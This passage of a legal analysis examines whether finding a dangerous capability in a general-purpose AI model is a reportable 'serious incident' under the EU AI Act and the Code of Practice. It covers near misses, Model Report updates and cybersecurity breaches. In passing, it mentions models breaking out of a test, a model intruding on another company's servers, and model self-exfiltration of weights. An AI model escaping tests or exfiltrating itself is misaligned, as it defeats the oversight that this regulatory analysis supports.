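Other Union laws do cover potential harm. The Medical Devices Regulation uses almost the same wording as the 2021 draft, and the Commission presumably copied it from there. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services, and the NIS2 Directive uses the similar phrase "capable of causing". But the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability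 in their product only if somebody is actively exploiting it. Reporting other vulnerabilities is voluntary. A newly found capability is perhaps most similar to a newly found vulnerability, so the AI Act is less unusual than the comparison with medical devices suggests.

### Systemic risk and the recitals

The parts of the Act on models offer better support for a wide reading. Recital 110 counts both actual and foreseeable effects as systemic risks, and its examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health. It also lists offensive cyber capabilities and ways models could make weapons easier to obtain. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also covers both actual and foreseeable effects.

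One could therefore argue that the incidents providers report under Article 55 should include effects that have not happened yet, because Article 55 exists to address systemic risk and systemic risk includes such effects. Leaving them out also produces odd results. A model's faulty medical advice can be a serious incident if it puts one patient in hospital, although hardly anyone would call that systemic. Yet the discovery that the same model can help a novice make a pathogen would not count, even though recital 110 describes risks very close to this one.

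The results are odd, but the argument merges two terms that the legislators defined separately. "Systemic risk" determines which models belong to the class and what their providers must assess and mitigate, while "serious incident" determines what they must report. The Act also has a general word for harm that has not happened, "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If the legislators had wanted providers to report newly discovered systemic risks, they could have used that word in point (c).

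For high-risk systems, the Act requires some risks to be reported even if nobody has been harmed. Under Article 20(2), a provider that becomes aware that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate immediately and inform the market surveillance authorities. Under Article 26(5), organisations that use such systems must inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using the system may present such a risk, and also if they identify a serious incident. If "serious incident" already included harm that might happen, the first of these two duties would be largely redundant.

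Once those rules apply, a hospital that discovers a dangerous flaw in its diagnostic software will therefore have to report it before any patient is hurt. Article 55 has no equivalent duty for a company that discovers its model can plan an attack on the hospital. The gap is strange, because the legislators thought these models dangerous enough to need their own chapter. But it makes a wide reading of "serious incident" harder to defend, since the Act has separate wording for reporting a risk.

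Recital 115 deals directly with Article 55. Its first sentence, as published in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, is about assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Under the second, the provider should keep track of an incident and report it only if, despite the provider's efforts to identify and prevent risks, "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The online edition ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* has the heading "Mandatory reporting of risk events", which makes the duty sound very wide, but the heading is the website's own and has no legal status.

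A capability discovery belongs to the earlier stage, because efforts to identify risks are supposed to produce such discoveries. The recital also weakens the argument about tracking, since it describes a provider tracking an incident after the model has caused it. The argument keeps some force, because a provider still needs some way of noticing incidents. The word "development" suggests that harm during a company's own training or testing can count even if no customer has used the version involved, but harm must still have occurred.

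Recital 155 gives little support for treating the reporting of serious incidents as preventive. It calls for providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale, partly so that they can deal in good time with risks that emerge when a system continues to learn. But it describes serious incidents as resulting from the use of a system and leading to the familiar harms. It also concerns only high-risk systems, and ai-act-law.eu lists it under Article 73.

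Even a more favourable recital could not by itself extend the definition of a serious incident to harm that has not happened. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that recitals have no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that they cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions.

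### Does the duty need to cover potential harm in order to work?

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists several objectives for incident reporting, including accountability, timely corrective action and public trust. The first is an "early warning system" that lets authorities identify potentially harmful patterns and important risks. The guidance excludes Article 55, but early warning is surely at least as important for models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The first serious incident involving such a weapon could also be the worst, and reporting it afterwards would do little to help the victims.

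This argument fits a principle of Union law: if a provision is open to several interpretations and only one ensures that it remains effective, courts should prefer that one. The Court applied this principle in *Saarland* (1988), which also concerned the timing of a duty to provide information. Under the Euratom Treaty, governments must send the Commission data about plans to dispose of radioactive waste, so that it can determine whether a plan is liable to contaminate another member state. The Treaty does not give a deadline. In a dispute over the French nuclear power station at Cattenom, the Court held that a government must send the data before it authorises the disposal, because otherwise the Commission's opinion would come too late to influence the decision.

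Despite the resemblance, the Euratom provision already covered plans and the contamination they were liable to cause. It left open only when the data had to arrive, and the Court filled that gap. Article 3(49) has no comparable gap, because it addresses whether harm must have resulted.

*Sturgeon* (2009) is a better precedent for a wide reading, because the Court went well beyond what the text provided. The EU regulation on air passengers' rights gives people fixed compensation if their flight is cancelled. For delayed flights, it mentions only help such as meals and, in some cases, a refund. The Court still decided that passengers who arrive three or more hours late can claim the same compensation. It relied on the regulation's aim of protecting passengers, on a recital and on the principle of equal treatment, since both groups lose a similar amount of time. In *Nelson* (2012), the Court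 rejected the airlines' objections, including that this violated legal certainty.

The Court does sometimes add to a text, then. But the recital in *Sturgeon* mentioned long delays, whereas recital 115 refers to a model that has caused an incident. The Court also had a reason outside the regulation to read it generously, because equal treatment ranks above ordinary legislation. An equivalent is hard to find here. The obvious candidate is the precautionary principle. In the litigation over the export ban on British beef, the Court held in 1998 that the institutions may protect human health without waiting until the seriousness of a risk becomes fully apparent. But allowing public authorities to act early is very different from imposing on companies a reporting duty that the legislators did not enact.

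The claim that the duty would otherwise be ineffective is also exaggerated. A report made after harm can still serve as an early warning of further harm. If a chatbot's advice about medication kills one person, a prompt report might prevent more deaths. The rest of the Act also addresses dangers before they cause harm. Point (b) imposes a duty to mitigate risks, Article 90 allows the scientific panel to alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, and the Commission can demand information. These mechanisms may well be inadequate, particularly if nobody outside the company knows about the capability. But the principle of effectiveness protects a provision from becoming useless, and Article 55(1)(c) is not useless, even if it could be considerably more useful.

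*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. If that is right, it is a reason to worry about which incidents the legislators made reportable, but it does not help a court to read the existing text differently.

If a serious incident included harm that might happen, makers of high-risk systems would also have to report such harm, because Articles 55 and 73 share a definition. A company that found a flaw in its recruitment software would have at most 15 days to report that the flaw might cause discrimination, even if it had already fixed the problem and no employer had used the affected version. The definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Regulation, and nothing in Article 55 suggests a special meaning,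 so a court would have little support in the text for limiting the wide reading to models.

### Clear words and the risk of a fine

Purposive interpretation cannot deprive clear and precise wording of its effect. In *Vysočina Wind* (2022), a case about who pays for the disposal of old solar panels, the Court held that it cannot depart from a provision's meaning when that meaning is absolutely plain from the words.

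*Sturgeon* suggests that the judges do not always apply this limit strictly, and "leads to" is not entirely plain because it could describe a general tendency. But most of this doubt disappears because the Act has different words for risk and for likely harm, and the legislators removed the words that would have covered harm that might happen. It would be surprising if the Court found the same meaning in the words they left.

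The possibility of fines makes a wide reading even less likely. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court held that authorities cannot impose a penalty, even a non-criminal one, without a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to report a serious incident, so the provider can reasonably expect to know from the text which events it must report.

This does not entitle providers to a precise checklist. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations argued that "serious negligence" was too vague a basis for penalising pollution at sea. The Court disagreed, because the concept was well established in the member states' legal systems. So a provider could not escape a fine just because the Act leaves "serious harm" to be worked out case by case. The provider can look at the injury and take legal advice.

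Potential harm is different because the missing information is much more basic. Nearly every advanced model can do something that might lead to a death. Its provider may have hundreds of test results showing that it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, writes exploitable code or helps with questionable chemistry. If the definition covered potential harm, the provider would need to know how likely, how severe and how imminent the harm must be, and whether to take its safeguards into account. Neither the definition nor Article 55 specifies any of this. The Court would have to invent the criteria or leave companies to guess them under threat of a fine.

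Even if the Court adopted a wide reading, the first provider affected would probably not be fined. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and it would be hard to call a company negligent for following the ordinary meaning of a definition. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court also accepted that authorities may be unable to penalise conduct under a new interpretation that was not reasonably foreseeable when the conduct took place.

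A provider that ignores what it has discovered cannot rely on legal certainty as a defence, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is worded clearly enough. The Commission could still pursue a company that learned its model can plan attacks on power grids and did nothing.

Purpose matters more when something has gone wrong and the text is unclear about whether it counts. For example, it is unclear whether corrupted data is damaged property, or whether a model connected to a few lines of test code is an AI system. A court could reasonably choose the answer that gets the information to the AI Office, and could for the same reason expect providers to keep records of warnings that later prove relevant. A court has no such choice to make about a capability that has harmed nobody. Signatories to the Code of Practice should interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, but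 that rule applies only to the Code's commitments and cannot alter Article 3(49).

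## How do the Code's incident commitments treat a capability that has harmed no one?

Article 55 does not list what model providers must report, and it sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the missing deadline as one reason authorities cannot enforce the duty in practice. That seems too strong, because a company that kept quiet about a death for six months would be late on any reading. But providers do need more detail, and signatories of the Code of Practice get it from Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), which sets out how they should look for serious incidents, what they should report and when.

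Under Commitment 9, signatories have to collect and keep information about dangers that have not yet hurt anybody, which can include a newly found capability, but they do not have to send the AI Office an incident report about it. The duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to an exception because it can apply even if nobody outside the company is harmed, though it still requires that a breach has happened.

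The commitment applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before and after release. A signatory would therefore have to report a training run that caused serious harm, even if no customer had used the model yet. The definition of a serious incident stays the same throughout the lifecycle.

### How signatories look for incidents

Under Measure 9.1, signatories consider the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5. These include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) and evaluations run by the wider community. They also include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people are using the model. Signatories must then review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

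They must also help others report incidents by telling users and the companies that build on the model which reporting channels are available. This partly makes up for a gap in the Act. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that Article 55 binds providers but not deployers, the organisations that use AI in their work. If a model's error injures a patient, the hospital will probably know before the model's developer does. Measure 9.1 does not oblige the hospital to report anything, but the hospital should at least know whom to contact.

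A company that searches in this way will find many capability discoveries. AI research papers seldom describe an actual injury and much more often describe what a model did in a test. Bug bounties aim to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. One could therefore argue that the drafters must have had a broad idea of a serious incident, or they would not have directed signatories to look for incidents in such places.

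This is not a strong argument, because a search nearly always has to cover more than what it is meant to find. A provider might read a paper about a new attack method, recognise the method in its own logs, and discover that it had already harmed a customer. The monitoring in Measure 3.5 also has a separate purpose. Signatories gather information about a model's capabilities, including those that have harmed no one, to judge whether its systemic risks are still acceptable and whether they need to update the Model Report, in which they justify those risks to the AI Office.

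Signatories and the AI Office are still discussing how the monitoring should work. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support the monitoring at a meeting of the Code's signatory taskforce on 17 July 2026. If companies collect much more of this information, they will find more capabilities that their pre-release tests missed.

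### What goes into a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories must track, document and report to the best of their knowledge. The right-hand column below shows what a company could enter if a researcher had shown that its model can plan an intrusion into a power grid, but nobody had tried it on a real grid.

| Item | Information required | What the company could enter |
|---|---|---|
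| 1 | Start and end dates of the incident | The date of the researcher's test |
| 2 | Resulting harm, and the victim or affected group | Nothing |
| 3 | Chain of events that led to the incident | The steps of the test |
| 4 | Model involved | The model's name |
| 5 | Material available on the model's involvement | The test records |
| 6 | The signatory's response | Any new safeguards |
| 7 | What the signatory recommends that authorities do | Possibly a warning to grid operators |
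| 8 | Root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failed safeguards | An explanation of how the researcher got the result |
| 9 | Patterns from monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses | Nothing, as there is no incident to connect them to |

Much of this would be useful to the AI Office, and items 6 to 8 might be very useful. But item 2 presupposes that somebody or something has suffered harm. Signatories may leave gaps in a report only where they "do not yet have" the information. This provision is for a company that knows there has been an accident and is still finding out how many people it injured. In the power-grid example, the company isn't missing any information, because it knows there are no victims.

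Commitment 9 mentions near misses only in item 9. The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A signatory includes near misses in an incident report only if it can reasonably assume that they are connected to a serious incident, so a near miss does not trigger a report by itself.

The fields of the Commission's November 2025 form match this list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's stated aim was to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help providers keep their commitments under the Code. The Commission apparently did not intend to collect any new kind of information.

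act legal remarks that one would expect the form to ask whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. That omission is only a nuisance. Leaving out any way to mark a report as precautionary would be more significant if the Commission had wanted to hear about dangers before they caused harm, and nothing in act legal's account suggests that the form has one.

This form is separate from the one for makers of high-risk systems. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) records that the Commission released the high-risk form for consultation a few weeks earlier.

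A company can voluntarily use the November form to tell the AI Office about a harmless discovery. Recital (j) of the chapter states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal comments that it "remains to be seen" whether this principle will hold in practice. A company that shares this doubt would probably not report voluntarily.

### When signatories must report

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for a first report according to what the model's involvement led to.

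| What the model's involvement led to | First report within | Counterpart in Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Point (b) |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | None |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Point (a) |
| Serious harm to a person's health, mental or physical | 15 days | Point (a) |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Point (c) |
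| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Point (d) |

The reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and only "exceptional circumstances" excuse a late report. The row on fundamental rights keeps the Act's wording without adding "serious" or "on a large scale". The Code therefore gives a signatory no basis for relying on the Commission's narrower view of point (c) to ignore a grave infringement of one person's rights.

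The first report covers items 1 to 7. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolving it. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that an intruder has copied its model's weights (its parameters). It must report within five days, by 6 March. If it reports on 6 March, it must send an update by 3 April. If it finishes its corrective measures on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Companies may combine several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadlines for the first.

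Measure 9.3 requires signatories to report if their model's involvement "led to" (past tense) one of these outcomes, or if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" such a causal relationship. Someone could argue that the second condition covers a capability discovery, since a provider that has seen its model plan an intrusion may well suspect that harm is likely.

But, as with the similar words in Article 73, the suspicion has to be about the causal relationship between the model and "the disruption", "the breach" or "the death". Suppose an attack has permanently disabled a substation and investigators find code on a seized laptop that looks like a particular model's work. The model's provider cannot prove that its model wrote the code but has good reason to suspect it, so it must report within two days. If the provider instead learns from a test that its model could disable a substation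 nine times out of ten, no disruption has occurred that the model could have caused.

The Code extends the reporting duty in Article 55 by requiring signatories to report an incident before they are sure that their model caused it. The duty still does not cover a capability that has harmed no one.

The glossary's definition of "resolved" fits this reading. A signatory has resolved a serious incident once it has adopted corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If a signatory discovered a capability that has harmed no one, it could assess and mitigate the risks, for example by strengthening its safeguards, but it would have no harm to rectify.

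### Which definition applies

The glossary opens with a rule that if the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition applies and prevails over any "alternative and/or competing interpretation" that the chapter's use of the term might suggest. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", so the term has that meaning throughout Commitment 9, including the requirement that a listed harm has resulted.

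Recital (i) of the chapter is the best support for a wider reading. Under it, signatories recognise that all the commitments should be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They also agree that this purposive interpretation is particularly important because AI develops quickly. If a company discovers that its model can help a novice make a pathogen, a prompt report would serve that objective. Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data.

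But recital (i) also gives every glossary term the meaning set out there, and the glossary defines "serious incident" by reference to the Act. The drafters seem to have foreseen creative interpretations of defined terms, and they ruled them out in advance. Signatories also have another way to inform the AI Office about risks, the Model Report. Measure 1.3, which lists grounds on which a signatory should reassess its whole approach to safety, puts serious incidents and near misses in one point and materially changed capabilities in another. This separation would be odd if a dangerous new capability were already a serious incident.

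Recital (i) is more useful for expressions the Act does not define, such as "relevant information" about serious incidents and "serious cybersecurity breach."

Earlier drafts of the Code carry little weight on this question because companies signed the final text. If the drafters had removed a broader duty from an earlier draft, no signatory would have promised to perform it. In the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters said they had mainly streamlined the structure, clarified and simplified the text, and added essential details, and that they would revise it again after feedback.

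Signatories also agree in recital (i) to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The most relevant guidance is the FAQ, where the European Commission applies the Act's list of harms to models and adds only cybersecurity breaches. In the same FAQ, the Commission says it "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they follow the Code. This expectation appears in an answer about how companies should behave while they are still putting the rules into practice, and the answer does not refer to serious incidents. A provider that told the AI Office about a worrying discovery would be acting in the spirit of that answer, but the Commission could hardly fine a provider for failing to be proactive.

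### Serious cybersecurity breaches

The five-day deadline applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this exfiltration as an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accessing or transferring the model's weights or associated assets from secure storage.

Such a breach need not cause any harm listed in Article 3(49). If a thief copies a model's weights and never runs them, nobody dies and no infrastructure fails. The company's property is probably also undamaged in the relevant sense, because its own copy is as usable as before. The theft could meet the definition if the thief had also taken customers' conversations, since that might infringe data protection law. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* criticises the Act's definition for leaving out many harms that are serious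 by common-sense standards. The theft of a model that can help people build weapons is a good example.

A signatory could argue that it has to report a breach only when one of the listed harms follows, because Commitment 9 is about serious incidents, the Act's definition of that term prevails, and Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines. The five-day limit would still have an effect on this reading, since a signatory would have five days instead of ten to report a breach that led to a death.

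The opposite reading is more convincing. Measure 9.3 treats a breach, like a death, as something the model's involvement has led to, and it mentions no further consequences. The drafters also chose exfiltration as their example, although stolen weights may cause harm only months later or never. If signatories could wait for that harm before reporting, the AI Office would usually hear about a theft too late to act. The glossary rule settles what "serious incident" means, but it does not obviously prevent signatories from promising to report something else as well.

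The European Commission agrees in its FAQ and goes further. It reads Article 55(1)(c) itself as covering such breaches, so that even companies that have not signed the Code must report them. A signatory that did not report stolen weights would be in a weak position, because it agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with such guidance. A company that has not signed would have a better defence, because authorities need a clear legal basis for a fine and neither Article 3(49) nor Article 55(1)(c) mentions breaches.

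The Commission explains that breaches may have implications for two other duties in Article 55, which are to mitigate systemic risks (point (b)) and to protect the model and its infrastructure (point (d)). This is a poor reason for calling breaches serious incidents. If possible implications for the duty to mitigate risks were enough, a capability discovery would qualify too. A company that finds out its model can plan attacks on power grids has to reconsider its safeguards at least as urgently as one that has suffered a minor theft.

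The Commission does not draw that conclusion, and its line between breaches and everything else is easier to defend on practical grounds. A breach happens at a particular time, and a company can usually recognise one and report it within five days. Capabilities come in degrees, and a large developer's testers may find slightly worrying ones every week. These are reasons for the legislators to treat breaches and capabilities differently, but they do not show that the legislators have done so.

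It is also unclear whose security has to be breached. The Commission's wording, "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and its reference to point (d) suggest a break-in at the provider. Measure 9.3 seems wider, because it covers breaches and cyberattacks that the model's involvement led to, and a model can be involved as the attacker. On that reading, even if the damage was slight, a signatory would have to report that its model had broken into another company's servers, as happened in 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

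Recital (i) favours the wider reading. Every signatory must assess the systemic risks of large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, and a model that breaks into somebody's servers is evidence about both. The Commission's wording does not exclude that reading, since a breach by a model is "related to" the model in the ordinary sense. A careful signatory would report such an intrusion if it was serious, although neither the glossary nor the FAQ specifies how serious it has to be.

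On either reading, the ability to commit a breach does not count as a breach. Developers sometimes test whether a model would copy itself by giving it a chance to take dummy files in a sealed environment. A model that takes them has shown a dangerous ability, and possibly a dangerous tendency, but its real weights have not left storage. Similarly, if a researcher finds a hole in a company's defences that would let someone steal the weights, there has been no breach as long as nobody has used it.

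The result changes if the test goes wrong and the model reaches the storage that holds its real weights. This is the closest a harmless discovery comes to being a serious incident under the Code, because the glossary requires only access. The event could be reportable even if the model copied nothing and the company shut it down within a minute.

Taken literally, the definition would cover too much. A developer might use its own model as an engineering assistant and let it move training files, including the model's weights. That is access "by the model itself", but nobody would call it a cybersecurity breach, and the company should not have to report it. The definition also has little application to models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody needs to take those weights out of secure storage. For such models, only the part of this trigger about cyberattacks matters.

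### Keeping records before anything has happened

Companies easily lose evidence about the lead-up to an incident, so signatories recognise in recital (j) that they cannot track, document and report the relevant information "only in retrospect".

This recital comes closer than any other passage in the Code to a duty to report in advance, because it uses the word "reported". But its conclusion justifies processes to "keep track of and document relevant information before serious incidents occur", and does not mention reporting. The most natural explanation is that a company needs good records from before an incident to write a good report after it. The recital does not require the company to send those records to anyone before an incident occurs.

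The recital removes most of the doubt about whether signatories must record capability discoveries. Article 55(1)(c) arguably requires this already, and signatories have now expressly recognised the reason for it. They do not need to record every odd chatbot answer, because recital (c) makes the level of detail in documentation proportionate to the systemic risk. A credible warning about attacks on power grids would still belong in the records.

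Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep all relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the documentation or of the serious incident, whichever is later. If a company records a researcher's warning in March 2027, it must keep the record until at least March 2032, even if no harm follows. If someone carries out the attack in June 2031, the company must keep the record until at least June 2036.

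The AI Office could demand such a record without an incident report, but only if it knew enough to ask. The record also shows when the company learned of the danger, which could be awkward after an attack. Some companies may be tempted to write as little as possible, although a signatory that did so would have trouble showing it had kept its commitment.

Employees may be a more reliable source of information. Measure 8.3 lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a signatory does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This protection does not depend on a serious incident, so an engineer who has seen the power-grid result could take it to the AI Office the same day, even though the company has no incident to report.

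## Is a capability discovery a "near miss", and what follows if it is?

The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". At first sight, this describes many capability discoveries well. For example, the public had access to a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, but nobody carried one out.

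A capability discovery alone is probably not a near miss, and even if it were, signatories would not have to report it separately. But a signatory that finds its model is more dangerous than it had thought may have to update its Model Report. The AI Office would then learn of the finding, though perhaps only weeks or months later.

### Two readings of the definition

On the narrow reading, a near miss is a particular episode that could have ended in a serious incident. It would be a near miss if a criminal used a model to break into a power grid's control system, and an operator noticed a strange command and disconnected the system in time. If a researcher got the same model to plan the same intrusion against a mock grid in a laboratory, that would not count, because the test could not have damaged a real grid.

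On the wide reading, the "situation" is that the public has access to a model with this ability, whether or not anyone has tried to misuse it. The word "situation" supports this reading, because a situation can last for months and an event usually does not. There is also more room for purposive interpretation than with "serious incident", because the Act has no definition of a near miss that could prevail over the Code's.

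The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, by its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would interpret legislation, and the same method works for near misses.

The ordinary meaning favours the narrow reading, because "ultimately did not" describes something that is over. While people can still use the model to plan attacks, we can say only that an attack has not happened yet.

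A supporter of the wide reading could reply that the situation ends when the company fixes the problem. If the ability was available from January until the company added safeguards in June, an attack could have happened in those five months but ultimately did not. This fits the words better, but it has the strange result that the finding would become a near miss only after the danger had passed. The company would also need to know that nobody had used the ability, which it often cannot know.

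The surrounding text supports the same reading. Measures 1.3 and 7.6 refer to near misses that "have occurred", and Measure 9.2 refers to individual or aggregate data on them. It is easy to count foiled attacks this way but hard to count an ability, which could be one near miss or one for every user who might have misused it. Measures 1.3 and 7.6 also list near misses separately from changed capabilities.

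The Code has another term, "systemic risk scenario", for a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model "might materialise". Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop such scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and they must do this before release. For example, a criminal group might use the model to disable a substation.

If the possibility of harm were enough for a near miss, releasing the model would turn many of these scenarios into near misses at once. Since near misses are a ground for updating the Model Report, the company might have to update it on the day of release because of dangers it already describes. "Serious incident" and "systemic risk" do not match exactly, because a single death can be a serious incident but is hardly a systemic risk. But a near miss concerns harm that could have happened and did not, while these scenarios concern harm that might still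 happen.

The Code's purpose also gives little support to the wide reading, because the Code has other ways of making companies respond to a dangerous finding. "Near miss" remains a useful term on the narrow reading, since it covers foiled attacks and cases where luck prevented harm.

The narrow reading still leaves some hard cases, mainly because the definition does not specify how close to harm an episode must come. If the police arrest someone who has a model's instructions for making a toxin and has bought the ingredients, that is clearly a near miss. But if an anonymous user obtains the same instructions and does nothing more, the provider cannot tell whether the user planned to poison someone and gave up or was only curious about the chemistry.

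The avoided harm must also be one that Article 3(49) covers. An attack that would at worst have cut the power for an hour, without hurting anyone or causing lasting damage, is not a near miss. Strictly, a failed attempt to steal a model's weights is not one either, unless the theft would have led to one of the listed harms. But since the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, signatories should probably treat a foiled theft as a near miss.

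A company may also discover a capability through a near miss. For example, a foiled attack on a power grid may be the first sign that its model can help with such attacks. The foiled attack is then the near miss, and the capability discovery is what the company learns from it about the model.

### What signatories do with near misses

Apart from the glossary, near misses appear in four places in the chapter. One concerns the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory describes its overall approach to managing systemic risk.

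| Provision | What the signatory does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Reassesses its Framework if near misses are likely to indicate that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable | The updated Framework, if the signatory changes it |
| Measure 2.1 | Takes near misses into account when listing the risks that could stem from a model | A description of how it identified the risks, in the Model Report |
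| Measure 7.6 | Updates the Model Report if near misses materially undermine its reasoning | The updated Model Report |
| Measure 9.2, item 9 | Includes data on near misses that are probably connected to a serious incident | The report on that serious incident |

None of these provisions requires a company to report an event just because it was a near miss. After a foiled attack, a company might conclude that its safeguards had worked as planned and that neither document needed to change. The AI Office might then never hear of the attack from the company. If the company did change its Framework, it would have to explain how and why in a changelog, which might mention the near miss.

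Measure 2.1 refers to near-miss information that signatories have "pursuant to Commitment 9", although that commitment mentions near misses only once. This suggests the drafters expected signatories to collect such information routinely, not just after a serious incident. But the duty is still only to collect the information and use it internally.

Measures 1.3 and 7.6 also cover near misses involving "similar" models, which the glossary defines as models that the signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances. These can include other companies' models. A foiled attack using one company's model could therefore oblige a competitor to update its Model Report, if the competitor learns of the attack. The Code does not require the first company to tell competitors about it.

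Classifying a discovery as a near miss would therefore change very little. It would give the company a ground for updating its Model Report, but a finding serious enough to matter will normally provide another. It would also make little difference to a later incident report, because Item 9 covers "any patterns" from monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, and near misses are only an example. A company reporting an attack on a grid might have to include earlier findings about its model even if it had not classified them as near misses.

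A near miss that has not materially undermined the Model Report should not require an update under Measure 7.6. One could argue that the label matters more than this, because point 4 of the measure lists near misses as a ground for an update without adding, as Measure 1.3 does, that they must reveal something important. But point 4 is only an example of a reason to believe that something has materially undermined the Model Report.

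### When a discovery requires a new Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. The measure gives five examples of such grounds.

Point 2 seems the most relevant to a capability discovery. It applies if the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances "have changed or will change materially", for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at run time. This fits well enough if someone discovers the dangerous ability by connecting the model to new software. But if a researcher merely finds a better prompt, only the company's knowledge of the model has changed, and a company that wanted to avoid an update could argue that point 2 doesn't apply.

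The glossary partly supports both sides. It defines model elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, which suggests that a better prompt does change them. But the stated aim of elicitation is to accurately measure the full range of capabilities that can likely be attained, and one can only measure what already exists.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, avoids the problem by adding "elicitation" to the ways capabilities may change. A signatory that copied this wording into its Framework would have to act on it, because Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement their Frameworks. But as METR notes, a Framework need not discuss Model Reports, so a company can leave this wording out.

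Even without such wording, point 5 of Measure 7.6 covers most of the same cases. It includes developments that undermine the "external validity" of the company's evaluations (how well the results predict what the model will do outside the test), better evaluation methods, and anything else suggesting that the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate". If the company had reported that its model could not plan an intrusion into a power grid and a researcher then shows that it can, the assessment was inaccurate, no matter how long the model had been able to do so.

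Point 1 can also apply. Under Measure 7.2(2), the Model Report must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold, and point 1 applies when one of them comes true. A company might write that its reasoning would fail if an evaluator got the model to complete a simulated grid intrusion without expert help. If a researcher then does this, the condition is met even though the model is unchanged. The company writes the list itself, however, and may not have foreseen the ability in question. Such a discovery could still qualify, because the five points are only examples.

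The requirement that the finding materially undermine the justification is much harder to meet. The finding may fall within the safety margin that the company left for undetected abilities. The company may also have assumed from the start that its model could plan intrusions and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. If a researcher then finds the ability in a version without those safeguards, the company's justification may be as good as before. The case for an update is much clearer if the finding moves the model into a higher risk tier (a level of danger the company defined in advance), which is also the example in METR's template.

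A company might also argue that a newly found ability adds little danger because a competitor's model already has it. In July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed related reasoning in the "marginal-risk" clauses of companies' frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses cover cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It would presumably be just as reluctant to accept a competitor's model as a reason for leaving a Model Report unchanged.

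### How late the AI Office may learn of a discovery

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The Code does not specify how long that is. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish any update the change requires before releasing the new version, but this deadline does not apply to a discovery about a version already on the market. METR's template commits a company only to a "timely" update.

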